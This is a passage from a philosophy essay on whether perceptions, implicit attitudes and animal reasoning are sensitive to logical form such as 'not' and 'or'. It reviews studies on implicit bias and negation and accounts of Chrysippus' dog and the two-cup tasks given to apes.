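The philosopher Hugh Mellor replied that the experience could hardly be contradictory unless it contained the concept of motion. In his view, the person has two conflicting inclinations to believe, which come from separate mechanisms, one that detects motion and another that detects change of place. Crane (1988), in *Concepts in Perception*, accepts that there may be two mechanisms, but repeats that a mere inclination to believe that the stone is moving should disappear once the person knows that it isn't.

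Mellor's suggestion does weaken the example in another way. When a car runs on rollers in a garage, its speedometer may show 50 miles an hour while its satellite navigation shows it parked. The two readings conflict, but neither has a "not" in it. The same may be true of our experience of the stone, and the contradiction may appear only when we put that experience into words. Crane nearly grants this when he writes that a believer would naturally describe the output of the visual system as a contradiction, while a scientific theory would give a more complex description. The waterfall illusion is therefore weaker evidence about logical form than the simpler observation that nobody infers one perception from another.

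### "Not" in perception

Tyler Burge and Ned Block, philosophers who draw heavily on the science of vision, hold that perception has no logical connectives. Burge compares the content of a perception to a phrase like "that brown cube", which picks out and describes a thing but is not a sentence, so it cannot be negated or put after an "if". Block emphasises how much perceptions are like pictures. A picture can show a bare mat, or a mat with a dog on it, but it is hard to draw a picture that shows only that the cat is not on the mat and leaves open what, if anything, is.

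In a related argument, Burge opposes theories on which a creature must have concepts or draw inferences before it can perceive things as being a certain way. Breed (2020) replies in *Perception and Inference* that perceptions do have the kind of content that can figure in inferences, because having a perception changes what the perceiver is entitled or committed to. A person who believes that a cup is yellow because she sees that it is does have a reason for her belief, and not just a cause of it. But Heck argues in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* that a perception can give a reason for a belief without having conceptual content. If so, the fact that perceptions support beliefs does not show that the two have the same structure.

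A better challenge to Burge and Block comes from cases in which people seem to see that something is missing. In Anna Farennikova's example, you leave your laptop on a café table and come back to find it gone. She argues that you literally see its absence, because your visual system compares what is on the table with an image of the expected laptop. She may well be right, but a mechanism can detect mismatches without having a general "not". To have one, it would also have to be able to negate other contents and use the results in something like a disjunctive syllogism, and the café example doesn't show that it can do either.

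Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue that some of the visual system's representations are nevertheless like language. People who are keeping track of several objects can forget one object's colour while remembering its shape, which suggests that the representation of each object has separate parts, much as a sentence has a subject and predicates. If this argument is right, some perceptions have a logical form in Madva's broad sense, which covers what features belong to what things. But his condition requires a state to *respond* to the form of other states, and the perception of the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't, whatever its own structure.

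### Implicit bias as imagery and as imagination

Mental images are in some ways more like perceptions than like the imaginings of the restaurant scenes. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, uses them to explain implicit bias, which he takes to be behaviour that goes against what people say they believe. Someone who thinks skin colour makes no difference to her may still stand slightly further from people of another colour in a lift. Nanay accepts evidence that the state behind such behaviour is insensitive to negation, but he also thinks it combines with what people know in ways too complicated for a simple association. He therefore suggests that it is mental imagery rather than a belief or an association. He defines mental imagery as perceptual processing that sensory input does not directly trigger, such as picturing an apple or having a tune stuck in one's head. Such imagery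 can be involuntary, and he thinks it can also be unconscious.

Nanay holds that imagery represents things as perception does, and so takes no part in inferences, but that it can still be sensitive to meaning. If you look at an apple on a desk, shut your eyes and prepare to pick it up, and someone tells you that she has moved it fifty centimetres to your left, you can still find it, because your image of the apple combines with what she told you. Nanay also asks the reader to picture a disliked politician playing golf, and then falling face down in the mud. The politician and the fall are both unpleasant, but the resulting image is pleasant, and Nanay thinks that no inference was needed to reach it.

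This gives another possible explanation of the tea party. A child could picture juice in both cups, see one cup tip over, picture the juice running out and point to the cup that has none left in her image. She would not need a representation with logical form. The explanation is less plausible for the diner who was told that there was no ranch dressing, and it does not obviously cover the cashier's arithmetic. Some of what we call imagining may therefore be sensitive to logical form while the rest is not.

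The apple also raises a difficulty for Nanay. If the speaker had said that she had *not* moved the apple, you would have reached for its old position, so the imagery that guides your hand can respond to "not". He could say that you first understand the sentence and that your new belief then changes the image. But then he needs to explain why the same thing does not happen when someone reads that old people are not bad drivers, since he says that negation leaves the image of bad driving unchanged. Perhaps the difference is that "not moved" specifies where to picture the apple, while "not bad drivers" leaves open what to picture instead. If so, reading "old people drive carefully" should weaken a bias more easily than reading a denial that they drive badly.

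Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *Biased by our Imaginings*, makes the similar-sounding proposal that implicit biases are unconscious imaginings. She sees it as an advantage of her view that different biases can have different structures. Nanay says that she would let at least some of these imaginings be propositional attitudes, which he considers too close to the view that biases are beliefs. He also regards imagination as one special use of mental imagery, and thinks the claim that imagination can be unconscious is much more controversial than the claim that imagery can.

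The two proposals therefore require different accounts of imagination. Nanay needs the relevant states to be picture-like in every case, because that is how he explains their insensitivity to logical form. He cannot use the Possible World Box, since its contents have the same form as beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett needs a broader category that includes states with and without propositional structure, and both sorts must be able to occur unconsciously. She could use Nichols and Stich's theory for the structured states. But if a bias were an imagining of that kind, the ordinary inference mechanism would work on it, and a plain denial should not make it stronger.

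## Implicit attitudes: a human state said to ignore "not"

Nanay treats implicit biases as mental images partly because he accepts evidence that they ignore "not". Madva devised his condition with the same evidence in mind. To explain why people's automatic reactions can keep contradicting what they sincerely think, he proposed that the reactions come from a state that is not a belief.

An implicit attitude is an evaluation or association that shows itself automatically, and psychologists measure it without asking people what they think. Many people who reject racism have negative implicit attitudes to black people. These attitudes seem to matter outside the laboratory too. In Swedish research that Madva cites, employers who implicitly linked Arab-Muslims or obese people with laziness and incompetence were less likely to contact job applicants from that group, even after the researchers accounted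 for the employers' stated attitudes.

The best-known measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), records how quickly people sort words and pictures with two keys. In one round, people might press one key for old faces and unpleasant words, and the other for young faces and pleasant words. In another round, the words swap keys. Someone who sorts faster in the first round counts as having an implicit preference for the young. In the Affect Misattribution Procedure, people briefly see a picture, then an unfamiliar symbol, such as a Chinese character. They say how pleasant they find the symbol. The experimenter asks them to ignore the picture, but they tend to like the symbol more if the picture showed something they like.

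Neither test measures an attitude directly. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, notes that scores on different tests of implicit bias do not correlate highly, and he doubts that a single kind of state underlies them all. Scores can also change quickly. Smokers deprived of nicotine show positive implicit attitudes to smoking, but after smoking, their attitudes are slightly more negative than non-smokers'. Madva adds that the scores reflect people's efforts to control their reactions as well as the reactions themselves.

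### Bob and the hidden words

Madva opens his paper with a case based on an experiment by Rydell and colleagues (2006). Participants saw photographs of a man called Bob and read about his good deeds. Before each photograph, the computer flashed a word such as "hate" or "death", too briefly for them to notice. The participants said they liked Bob, but their IAT scores showed dislike. Their stated opinions apparently came from the descriptions, and their implicit attitudes from the flashed words.

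Other researchers have not been able to repeat this result. Heycke and colleagues (2018) ran two registered replications, in which researchers commit to a method and an analysis before they collect data. The implicit measures did not follow the hidden words in either one. Aust, Heycke, Kurdi and colleagues then made two more attempts in *Of Two Minds*, with 593 participants in four countries and three languages, and with words shown for 13 to 27 milliseconds. They again found strong evidence against any split between the two kinds of evaluation, and call the original effect "replicably non-replicable".

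The experiment should therefore no longer count as evidence for Madva's view. It seemed to show that co-occurrence learning (learning driven only by which things a person meets together) could give someone an attitude opposed to everything they believed about Bob. That is more basic than Madva's first condition, which the experiment did not test directly because nobody compared a statement about Bob with its negation. The failed replications also do not show that implicit attitudes respond to "not". Madva relies on the experiment again later in his argument, where losing it weakens his case more.

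### Rejecting a stereotype

An early study seemed to show that implicit attitudes do respond to negation. Kawakami and colleagues (2000) showed people black and white faces, each paired with a trait word. One group pressed "NO" when the pairing fitted a racial stereotype, such as a black face with "athletic", and "YES" when it went against one, such as a white face with "athletic". After hundreds of trials, this group showed no bias on one measure. A group that did the reverse remained biased.

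But the successful group had both rejected stereotypes and affirmed their opposites, and either exercise could have produced the change. Gawronski and colleagues (2008) tested the two separately. All participants saw the same set of faces and words, but some only affirmed the pairings that went against stereotypes, while others only rejected the stereotypical ones. Affirming reduced implicit bias, but rejecting stereotypes increased it.

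This is what we would expect if implicit attitudes registered the face and the word together and ignored the "NO". It is also the real-life counterpart of the uncorrectable Madeleine, whose disposition to treat John as a mason grew stronger with every denial. Madva is cautious about what follows, because the different-different condition requires comparing the effects of affirming and rejecting the *same* pairings, which Gawronski and colleagues did not do. No one in their study affirmed stereotypes or rejected pairings that went against them. If rejecting "white and athletic" reduced bias just as affirming it does, the case that implicit attitudes ignore "not" would be much stronger.

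It is also unclear what the participants were thinking. Someone who presses "NO" may think "it is false that black people are athletic", "I object to this", or just "that's a stereotype, press the left key". Only the first thought negates the claim that black people are athletic. Attention may also have affected the results, since each group had to look out for a different kind of pairing.

In a study described by the Association of American Universities, researchers tracked people's cursor movements as they interpreted phrases such as "not hot". People responded more slowly to negated phrases. They first moved the cursor as if "not hot" were closer to "hot" than to "cold", and only later settled on something in between. If people need time to apply a "not" even when they are trying to understand it, they may have to respond in a fast task before they have finished applying it. Gawronski's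 result might then reflect a performance error, although that would explain a weak effect of negation more easily than a reversed one.

### Creatures that start and stop a scream

Moran and Bar-Anan (2013) used no stereotypes, hidden words or sentences. Their participants learned about four kinds of alien creature that differed in colour and shape. One appeared just before a horrible scream began, and another just before the scream stopped. The other two did the same for a relaxing melody. Madva reports the following pattern.

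| What the creature did | What people said | Implicit attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Started the melody | More liked | More liked |
| Stopped the melody | Less liked | More liked |
| Started the scream | Less liked | Less liked |
| Stopped the scream | More liked | Less liked |

The stated preferences make sense, since it is good when a creature ends a scream. The implicit attitudes depended only on which sound the creature appeared with. Madva mentions that Gawronski and colleagues found something similar. People said they liked a medicine that prevented something bad, but they implicitly disliked it.

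Without the Bob experiment, this is Madva's best evidence. The participants must have known the difference between starting and stopping to state the preferences they did. One reply, from the psychologist Jan De Houwer, is that people who see two things together tend to infer that they are alike, unless they learn otherwise. If so, a dislike of the creature that stopped the screams could be a belief based on that inference. Madva answers that these participants had learned otherwise.

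This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A person can believe both that a creature stops screams and that it appears when there is screaming. The second belief is true and gives some reason for unease, and a hurried test may detect this simpler belief. It is also debatable whether "start" and "stop" differ in logical form, or only in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do. The experiment counts against form-sensitivity only on Madva's broad use of the term.

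### Two wordings of one plan

Madva relies on a single study, by Mendoza and colleagues (2010), for the same-similar condition, which requires a state to respond similarly to thoughts that share a logical form. In the study's computer task, people press "shoot" when they see someone holding a gun and "don't shoot" when they see someone holding a mobile phone. Many participants, including African Americans, are quicker and more likely to shoot unarmed black people than unarmed white people. Some participants rehearsed a simple intention, "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun", while others rehearsed an "if-then" intention, "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot."

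The two intentions call for the same action in the same circumstances. Yet people who rehearsed the simple one did no better than people with no plan, while those who rehearsed the "if-then" version were significantly more accurate. Madva suggests that word order made the difference, because the "if-then" sentence mentions the gun and then the shooting, just as participants see the object and then press a key. Consistent with this, he cites Webb and Sheeran (2008), who found that after people form such plans, words for the cue bring the action to mind more easily, but not the reverse. An ordinary association, like that between salt and pepper, should work in both directions.

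Madva admits that the two sentences are not perfectly matched. Only one contains "if", and the simple one is ambiguous, since "with a gun" could describe how the participant will shoot. He proposes two better tests, "I will shoot, if I see a person with a gun", which keeps the "if" but changes the order, and "If a person with a gun I see, then shoot will I!", which keeps the order but is harder to follow.

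A more basic problem is that the study may not concern the implicit attitude. Madva notes that, according to statistical models that try to separate bias from people's control of it, "if-then" plans both weaken bias and help people to control it. Such a plan could improve control without the attitude responding to its wording. It could also be easier to remember under pressure than a differently worded plan with the same meaning. So the study gives little support to the claim that implicit attitudes violate the same-similar condition.

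### Evidence that logic gets through

By 2016 there was already evidence against this view. Rydell and colleagues (2007) found that reading statements such as "Bob continually yells at his wife in public" changed both stated and implicit attitudes to Bob, though stated attitudes changed after only 20 statements and implicit ones after about 100. Zanon and colleagues (2014) paired an unfamiliar word with a pleasant one, but told participants that the two words had opposite meanings. The participants implicitly disliked the unfamiliar word. In another experiment by the same group, telling people that two things occur together had the same effect as showing them the two things together.

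In *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, Kurdi and Banaji (2019) compared two ways of changing implicit attitudes, in research with 5,317 participants. Some participants repeatedly saw members of a category paired with good or bad things. Others only read a statement about the pairings they were going to see. When participants were tested immediately afterwards, the statements had changed IAT scores more than the pairings had. This would be surprising if implicit attitudes came only from seeing things together, because the participants who read the statement had not yet seen the pairings.

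Madva had objected that studies of this kind measured attitudes immediately, so they may have changed the test results briefly without changing the attitude. The objection still has some force, because Kurdi, Mann, Axt and Ferguson say in *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* that lasting change has rarely been demonstrated, especially from negative to positive. They found two procedures that overturned a negative implicit attitude when they measured it immediately. One gave people a new interpretation of what someone had done, and the other denied the original information and replaced it with something else.

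The two studies that bear most directly on logical form came after Madva's paper. In *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*, Kurdi and Dunham (2021) found that people who made a logical error with conditionals showed the same error in their implicit attitudes. Suppose, for example, that someone hears that if the light is blue, then Tom is kind, and she sees that the light is not blue. Nothing follows about Tom, but she might conclude that he is unkind, a mistake that logicians call denying the antecedent.

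The error is useful because it separates what people concluded from the words they encountered. In the example, "Tom" has appeared only with "kind", so co-occurrence alone should make her like him. If she implicitly dislikes him, the dislike must come from the conclusion she drew. Her bad reasoning does not count against form-sensitivity, since someone who misreasons with "if" has still noticed the word.

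But she may have worked out consciously that Tom is unkind, and that thought pairs Tom with something bad, so her implicit attitude need not have depended on the "if". Madva expressly allows for this, because he says that implicit attitudes respond to the order in which people *think* things as well as to what they see and hear. The result therefore refutes a theory on which only outside events matter, but it doesn't refute Madva's. His theory is at more risk when the person's own conclusion contains a "not". If she thinks "Tom is not kind", Tom and kindness occur together in her thought, so co-occurrence learning should make her like him.

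Kurdi, Weinreich, Dunham and Mandelbaum (2025) tested negation in *Logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes*, using adjectives with and without a clear opposite. Negating an adjective changed the implicit attitudes people formed, and the effect was stronger when the adjective had a clear opposite.

"Not tidy" can more or less be replaced by "messy", but "charismatic" has no clear opposite, so "not charismatic" leaves open what the person is like. Comparing the two kinds of adjective is meant to exclude simple associative explanations of why "not" has an effect. For example, "not" might be a slightly unpleasant word that makes anything near it less attractive, or it might draw attention away from the adjective and so weaken the link. Either process should work in much the same way for any adjective. It is easier to see why a clear opposite makes the effect stronger if the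 effect depends on what "not tidy" means as a whole.

The contrast counts against those two explanations, but it does not rule out every associative one. "Tidy" and "messy" are associated, as salt and pepper are, so reading "not tidy" may bring "messy" to mind, and the reader then thinks of the name and "messy" together. This explanation also predicts a stronger effect for adjectives with opposites. Logic alone does not predict that, because someone who is not tidy need not be messy and may be somewhere in between.

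This alternative cannot explain everything. "Tidy" on its own is just as closely associated with "messy", so if only the negated phrase has the opposite effect, something in the reader must have registered the "not". The simplest form of the claim that implicit attitudes ignore "not" is therefore false. It remains open whether the attitude itself responds to "not" or only to some effect of the person's understanding the sentence.

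### Logic acting through feeling

Madva's main reply to evidence of this kind is that logic affects implicit attitudes only indirectly, through feeling. When he reads that Bob yells at his wife, he feels uncomfortable. If he looks at Bob's face while reading many such sentences, the face alone will eventually make him slightly uncomfortable. Understanding the sentences produced the feeling, and repeatedly having that feeling while seeing the face produced the attitude. On this account, understanding a sentence can change the attitude even though the attitude itself is not sensitive to logical form, just as an argument for standing up can change someone's blood pressure by persuading them to stand.

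A study of persuasion gives some support for this. Briñol and colleagues (2009) gave people strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors at their university. Among those encouraged to think hard about the arguments, the strong ones led to less implicit bias than the weak ones. The effect depended on how many favourable thoughts participants listed, relative to unfavourable ones. Briñol and colleagues concluded that the arguments worked by giving people practice in evaluating black people favourably. If they are right, a good but dull argument might have no effect.

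The reply also explains the experiments on negation fairly well. Someone who reads that a man is not honest presumably feels differently about him from someone who reads that he is honest, without needing to think of an opposite. But the evidence for a separate route through feeling is now weaker. Madva says the best evidence would be a case in which something breaks the link between what people read and the attitude they form. His case was Bob, where hidden words seemed to override the descriptions, but nobody has been able to repeat that result. Kurdi and Banaji's finding is also awkward for him, since it is not obvious that one statement about the coming pairings would arouse more feeling than seeing them.

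Madva says what would count against his view. In his view, people in a bad mood while they read good things about Bob might not form a positive implicit attitude to him. People who read a string of pleasant but empty sentences, such as "Bob loves the taste of delicious food", might come to like him implicitly even if they know he is a murderer. And a surprise ending that reveals a trusted ally as a traitor might leave the old attitude in place. If implicit attitudes followed the information in such cases rather than the feelings, the indirect route could not be the whole explanation.

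### Unconscious beliefs or associations

Mandelbaum holds that implicit biases come from unconscious beliefs. On his view, a person with an implicit racial bias has a belief with the structure BLACK MALES ARE DANGEROUS, not just a link between the concepts BLACK MALE and DANGEROUS. That belief can combine with other beliefs, as "if there is smoke, there is fire" combines with "there is smoke".

His argument depends on distinguishing three things that psychologists call "association": learning through repeated pairing, a mental structure that is just a bare link (such as that between salt and pepper), and a way of moving from one thought to another. One can occur without another. Someone who usually goes to the pub at ten may move from thinking "it is 10pm" to thinking "I should go to the pub". Both thoughts are complete propositions, although only habit connects them. So even if people acquire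 their biases through repeated pairing, the biases need not be bare links.

To find out whether implicit attitudes are associative, Mandelbaum looks at what can change them. On the usual account, new experience can weaken an associative link, for example by pairing one item with something of the opposite value, but argument cannot. Someone who gets hungry at the sound of a bell because she has learned to associate it with meals will still get hungry after hearing good reasons not to be. Mandelbaum concludes that if argument or evidence can directly change an implicit attitude, the attitude is not an associative structure.

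Toribio (2018), in *Implicit Bias*, rejects this inference. She points out that information also changes states that few people would call propositional. Roughly a third of patients feel less pain after a placebo injection if someone has told them it is a painkiller. Similarly, people who like cheese enjoy the smell from a closed container when they think it contains cheese, but not the same smell when they think it contains faeces. We do not conclude that pain or disgust has the structure of a sentence. Toribio grants that these examples are not decisive, since some philosophers do think that emotions are judgements. She also thinks that a theory of implicit attitudes should explain their most characteristic feature, that they affect perception, action and decisions without our being aware of it, and that their occasional response to reasons is not central. She prefers the associative view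 because she thinks it makes better sense of attitudes that reflect structural social injustice.

Her examples work against Mandelbaum's claim about structure, but they also raise a question for Madva, who takes no side on structure. The patient's pain would presumably be different if the doctor had said that the injection was *not* a painkiller, so at face value the pain passes the different-different condition. Madva can answer that the pain responds to the patient's expectation and not to the form of what the doctor said. But beliefs formed from speech also depend on first understanding what someone said, so he needs a way to tell a direct response from an indirect one. The idea of a feeling that can be induced or blocked separately gives him a start, which is another reason the predictions about Bob matter.

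Other philosophers doubt that the states divide so neatly. Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements". According to Madva, Levy thinks they respond to some evidence and enter into some inferences, but too irregularly to be beliefs. Wesley Buckwalter favours a continuum with no sharp boundary between implicit attitudes and beliefs, and Stammers takes a similar view. Madva disagrees with all such views and says implicit attitudes are "wholly insensitive" to logical form.

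That claim is now hard to defend without the reply about feeling. The evidence is mixed, much as Levy would expect. Implicit attitudes were sensitive to "not" in one experiment but insensitive to the difference between starting and stopping a scream in another. These results would also fit Sullivan-Bissett's suggestion that different biases have different structures, and Mandelbaum's own doubt that the tests measure one thing.

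Even if Madva is wrong about implicit attitudes, he could be right that belief requires sensitivity to logical form. If implicit attitudes turn out to be sensitive to it, this requirement would give no reason to deny that they are beliefs. Madva would also lose his best example of a state in healthy adults that many people are tempted to call a belief but that lacks this sensitivity.

### How an attitude forms and what it can do afterwards

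Almost all of these experiments measure sensitivity in formation. The researchers vary a "not" or an "if" and look at the resulting attitude. They do not usually test sensitivity in use, which is how the attitude then combines with other thoughts. Madva's examples of Madeleine's reasoning about her friends are closer to sensitivity in use.

Either ability could exist without the other. An attitude might form in response to a sentence that someone fully understood, yet afterwards only incline her towards or against a person. It would then resemble the rule of grammar in Stich's example, which the linguist cannot use in reasoning about Chomsky. Conversely, a belief that someone picked up only through repetition can still lead her to sensible conclusions.

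A 2005 study by Gawronski and colleagues, which Mandelbaum cites against the associative view, comes closer to testing use. People formed favourable implicit attitudes to someone who was disliked by a person they themselves disliked. If attitudes only spread from one thing to another, they should have disliked the second person too. They seem instead to have used their attitude to the first person to reach one about the second. But they disliked the first person explicitly as well as implicitly, so they could have reached the conclusion by ordinary reasoning, and their implicit attitude to the second person may only have reflected it.

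To find out whether an implicit attitude can itself serve as a premise, researchers would need one that conflicts with what the person openly thinks. The Bob procedure does not produce such conflicts, though it seemed to. Moran and Bar-Anan's scream-stopping creature might work instead, since people said they liked it but implicitly disliked it. Suppose they then learned that a new creature was its enemy. If they reasoned from their stated liking, they should dislike the new creature. If their implicit dislike merely spread to whatever they thought of alongside the first creature, they should implicitly dislike the new one too. They should implicitly like the new creature only if their implicit dislike of the first combined with the claim that the two are enemies.

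## The dog at the crossroads: inference without language

We can judge what a dog has concluded only by what it does. For more than two thousand years, philosophers have argued about an example that goes back to Chrysippus, a Stoic logician of the third century BC. His own account is lost, but the sceptic Sextus Empiricus reports it. A hunting dog comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent of its quarry, and runs down the third without sniffing. According to Sextus, Chrysippus held that the dog "in effect reasons" that the quarry went one of three ways, that it went neither this way nor that, and so that it went the other way.

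Call the roads left, middle and right. The disjunctive syllogism removes one alternative at a time, so the dog has to use it twice:

1. The quarry took the left, the middle or the right road.
2. It did not take the left road, so it took the middle or the right.
3. It did not take the middle road, so it took the right.

A dog that reasoned like this would clearly meet Madva's condition, because what it concluded from the middle road would depend on an "or" that it already accepted. Davidson, who denied that a dog could believe a squirrel was in a tree, would deny that it could believe even the first premise. Aberdein observes in *Logic for Dogs* that philosophers who deny that the dog reasons logically usually argue that it cannot form the premises. If it could, it would already be so close to human thought that the syllogism would seem a minor addition.

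The story is poor evidence about real dogs. The ancient versions differ on whether the dog had two or three possible roads, and whether it was chasing a hare or tracking its master. When scholars at Cambridge debated the matter before King James in 1615, Matthew Wren replied that the dog just followed the scent. Coleridge later suggested that a breeze had brought the scent down the remaining road. They may have been right, but we would still not know what a dog could work out where scent gave no help.

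Chrysippus may not have meant that the dog really reasons. He thought animals were not rational, and "in effect" suggests that the dog only behaves as if it went through the steps. Philo of Alexandria attributed the dog's choice to a natural capacity, and Aberdein adds that people, too, seldom think of syllogisms when looking for something. But people can draw an inference without rehearsing it, so this does not rule out reasoning in the dog. We still need an account of how the dog could get to the right road without "or" and "not".

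### Contraries and causal expectations

The "or" is fairly easy to remove. Aberdein describes a way of reading "the hare went this way or that way" as "if the hare did not go this way, it went that way". On this reading, the dog accepts that if the quarry took neither the left nor the middle road, it took the right. The dog then needs only the rule for inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P. But the "if" clause still contains a "not".

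José Luis Bermúdez (2006), in *Animal reasoning and proto-logic*, argues that animals without language might have counterparts of familiar kinds of reasoning without using logical concepts. His "proto-logic" replaces "not" with pairs of contrary predicates, such as "present" and "absent", which cannot both apply to the same thing at once. A dog that represents its quarry as absent from the left road does not have to form the thought that the quarry is there and then negate it. In place of "if", the dog has causal expectations, such as expecting food when someone opens a certain cupboard.

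The dog then reasons from the expectation that a quarry absent from the left and middle roads will be present on the right one. It finds the quarry absent from both, so it expects the quarry to be on the right.

Contraries are less flexible than "not". We can put "not" in front of any thought, including a complicated one such as "the hare runs whenever the dog barks", which has no ready contrary. A creature that relies on contraries needs a separate pair for each subject, and some pairs don't support reasoning by exclusion, since a stone that isn't hot need not be cold. "Present" and "absent" work at the crossroads because there is nothing in between.

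The causal expectation is harder to accept. The quarry's absence from two roads does not cause it to be on the third. Perhaps the dog expects, more generally, that an animal that runs into a junction will come out somewhere. Bermúdez would then have to explain how the dog gets from this to an expectation about the right-hand road at a junction it has never seen. If the dog could do this at any junction, with any number of roads, it would be hard to deny that it had something very like "or".

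*Animal Reasoning* raises a different objection, that a representation of absence would still work as logical negation, so a creature without language could not have one. It also cites experiments on false belief, pretence and communication as evidence that at least some primates have difficulty representing absent things. It suggests instead that an animal notices a clash between what it expected and what it meets. For example, a dog might expect scent on the left road and find none. This explains why the dog gives up on the left road, but not why it should then be confident about the right one.

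### Probabilities over a map

Michael Rescorla thinks the dog may not be doing anything like logic. His *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009) contrasts two extreme views. Davidson and others hold that thought requires language, while Fodor and others hold that animals think in fundamentally the same way as we do. Rescorla explores a position in between, on which animals think but in a different way from us, and he places Bermúdez there too. His own proposal, which draws on robotics, is that the dog has a mental map of its surroundings, assigns a probability to each place where the quarry might be, and updates these probabilities as it sniffs.

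Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose that the dog starts by treating the three roads as equally likely. If the quarry has passed along a road, the dog has a 90 per cent chance of smelling it there, and it never smells the quarry where it hasn't been. If the quarry took the left road, then, there was only a 10 per cent chance that the dog would smell nothing there, and the same goes for the middle road. If it took the right road, the dog was certain to smell nothing on the other two. The rule for updating, Bayes' theorem, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what the dog found, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

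Probability of the right road = (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1) = 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No scent on the left | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| No scent on the left or in the middle | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The dog has good reason to run down the right road without sniffing, since the quarry is getting away and is probably there. Nothing in the dog needs to stand for "or" or "not". Spreading probability over three roads serves the function of "or", and lowering one of the probabilities serves the function of "not". Rescaling then makes the right road more likely when the others become less likely. If the dog's nose were perfect, the 0.1 would become 0 and the right road would reach 1, which is the answer the disjunctive syllogism gives.

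Fodor argued for a language of thought on the grounds that our best scientific theories of the mind assume one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains. In *Thinking with maps*, Elisabeth Camp (2007) asks whether thought could occur in maps, and argues that the parts of a map can be rearranged just as those of Fodor's inner sentences can. Each marker on a map shows where something is, and the markers can go in different places. A creature that can mark the hare as north of the stream can use the same two markers to put the stream north of the hare, so its thoughts would be systematic even though none of them was built like a sentence.

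Camp makes a similar point about baboons in Lurz's edited collection (2009). Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth had argued that baboons need a language of thought to cope with their complicated social lives. Camp replies that theorists tend to assume that thought must resemble either images or language, and so neglect other possibilities. She also warns that any speculation about the form of thought is risky.

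Ordinary maps can't easily represent "or". Rescorla uses probabilities to solve this problem for questions about where things are, but it is much less clear how a map could represent that either the hare has escaped or the dog's master is angry.

### Telling the dogs apart

The dog runs down the right road on each of these accounts, so we cannot tell from the story which one is correct. But the accounts differ about what the dog would do if the circumstances changed.

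If rain has cut the dog's chance of smelling a quarry that has passed to 50 per cent, finding no scent on two roads raises the probability of the right road only to 0.5. If hares seldom take the right road and the dog starts by giving it a probability of 0.1, that probability rises only to about 0.53, even with the dog's usual sense of smell. A dog that used probabilities should hesitate in both cases, and perhaps sniff the right road or go back to the left one, whereas a dog that treated "no scent" as "did not go this way" would run on regardless. Bermúdez's dog would also run on if it classed the quarry as absent from any road where it smelled nothing.

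However, hesitation would not prove that the dog uses a map, because a dog that reasons by disjunctive syllogism can also be unsure of its premises. If it thinks there is a one in six chance that it missed the quarry's scent on one of the first two roads, it should be at most five-sixths sure of its conclusion, which is the same 0.83.

Another test would be to let the dog sniff the right-hand road too and find nothing. If the dog has the probabilities in the table, each road's probability returns to a third, and it should start sniffing again. A dog that had deduced that the quarry took the right-hand road would face a contradiction, and must give up either a report from its nose or the assumption that the quarry took one of the three roads. It might reasonably look for tracks leading back the way it came. A dog with a richer map could give some probability to the quarry's having doubled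 back from the start, so this test would be most useful if one already knew which places the dog was considering.

The best way to distinguish the accounts would be to test the dog on something other than places. Suppose that each day either a bell or a whistle signals food, but never both, and which one does so varies. One morning the dog hears the bell and no food comes. If it has a general "or" and "not", it should expect food at the whistle, even without training on this pattern. On Bermúdez's account, it should expect this only if it has learned a suitable expectation about the two sounds. A dog that could reason only with a map of places could not represent which sound signals food. Success would therefore count against a purely spatial map, although the dog might still be assigning probabilities to the two sounds.

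Real dogs do not seem especially good at this sort of problem. Brauer, Kaminski and colleagues (*Making inferences about the location of hidden food*) gave dogs, chimpanzees and bonobos various clues to where food was. The dogs did better than the apes with human signals such as pointing, but worse with physical clues such as the noise of food in a shaken cup.

### Two cups

Psychologists use a simpler version of the crossroads in the laboratory, called the two-cup task. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups, shows the animal that one cup is empty, and lets it choose. Call (2004, *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*) gave the task to 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. Sometimes he let them look into a cup, and sometimes he shook it, so that any food inside rattled.

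As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food when Call showed them only the empty one. They also did so when he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. In that case they had neither seen nor heard the food, and had not seen that the cup was empty. Only nine of the 30 apes were individually above chance in both the visual and the sound tests. Control tests indicated that the apes were not simply drawn to noisy cups or put off by shaken cups that stayed silent, and had not learned to use the noise as a cue during the study. Call concluded that they understood that food causes the rattle.

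The shaken cup gives some support to Bermúdez's idea that causal expectations can stand in for "if". An ape that expects food to rattle can take silence as a sign that the cup is empty. But it then has to get from the empty cup to the other one, and there are three common explanations of how it does so:

- It avoids the empty cup. Only one other cup is left, so it takes that one, without needing any view about what is inside.
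- It treats each cup as a separate possibility. At first there may be food on the left and there may be food on the right. When the left cup turns out to be empty, the ape drops that possibility, but the right cup remains a "maybe" and is no more likely than before.
- It deduces that the food is in the other cup. The food is on the left or on the right, and it is not on the left, so it must be on the right.

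An ape would choose the same cup in each case. Mody and Carey (2016) point out that several species search in a way that looks deductive, and they devised a four-cup task to test whether the subject is certain about the remaining cup. *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* likewise distinguishes avoiding an empty cup from understanding that what is true of one cup depends on what is true of the other.

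In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* (2022), Call later tested whether apes merely avoid the empty cup. He used three cups and hid food in one of two that stood behind a barrier, then showed the apes which of those two was empty. If the apes had only avoided the empty cup, they should have had no preference between the others, but they preferred the one that had been behind the barrier. However, an ape that treated the two cups behind the barrier as separate possibilities would have done the same, because it had no reason to expect food in the third cup.

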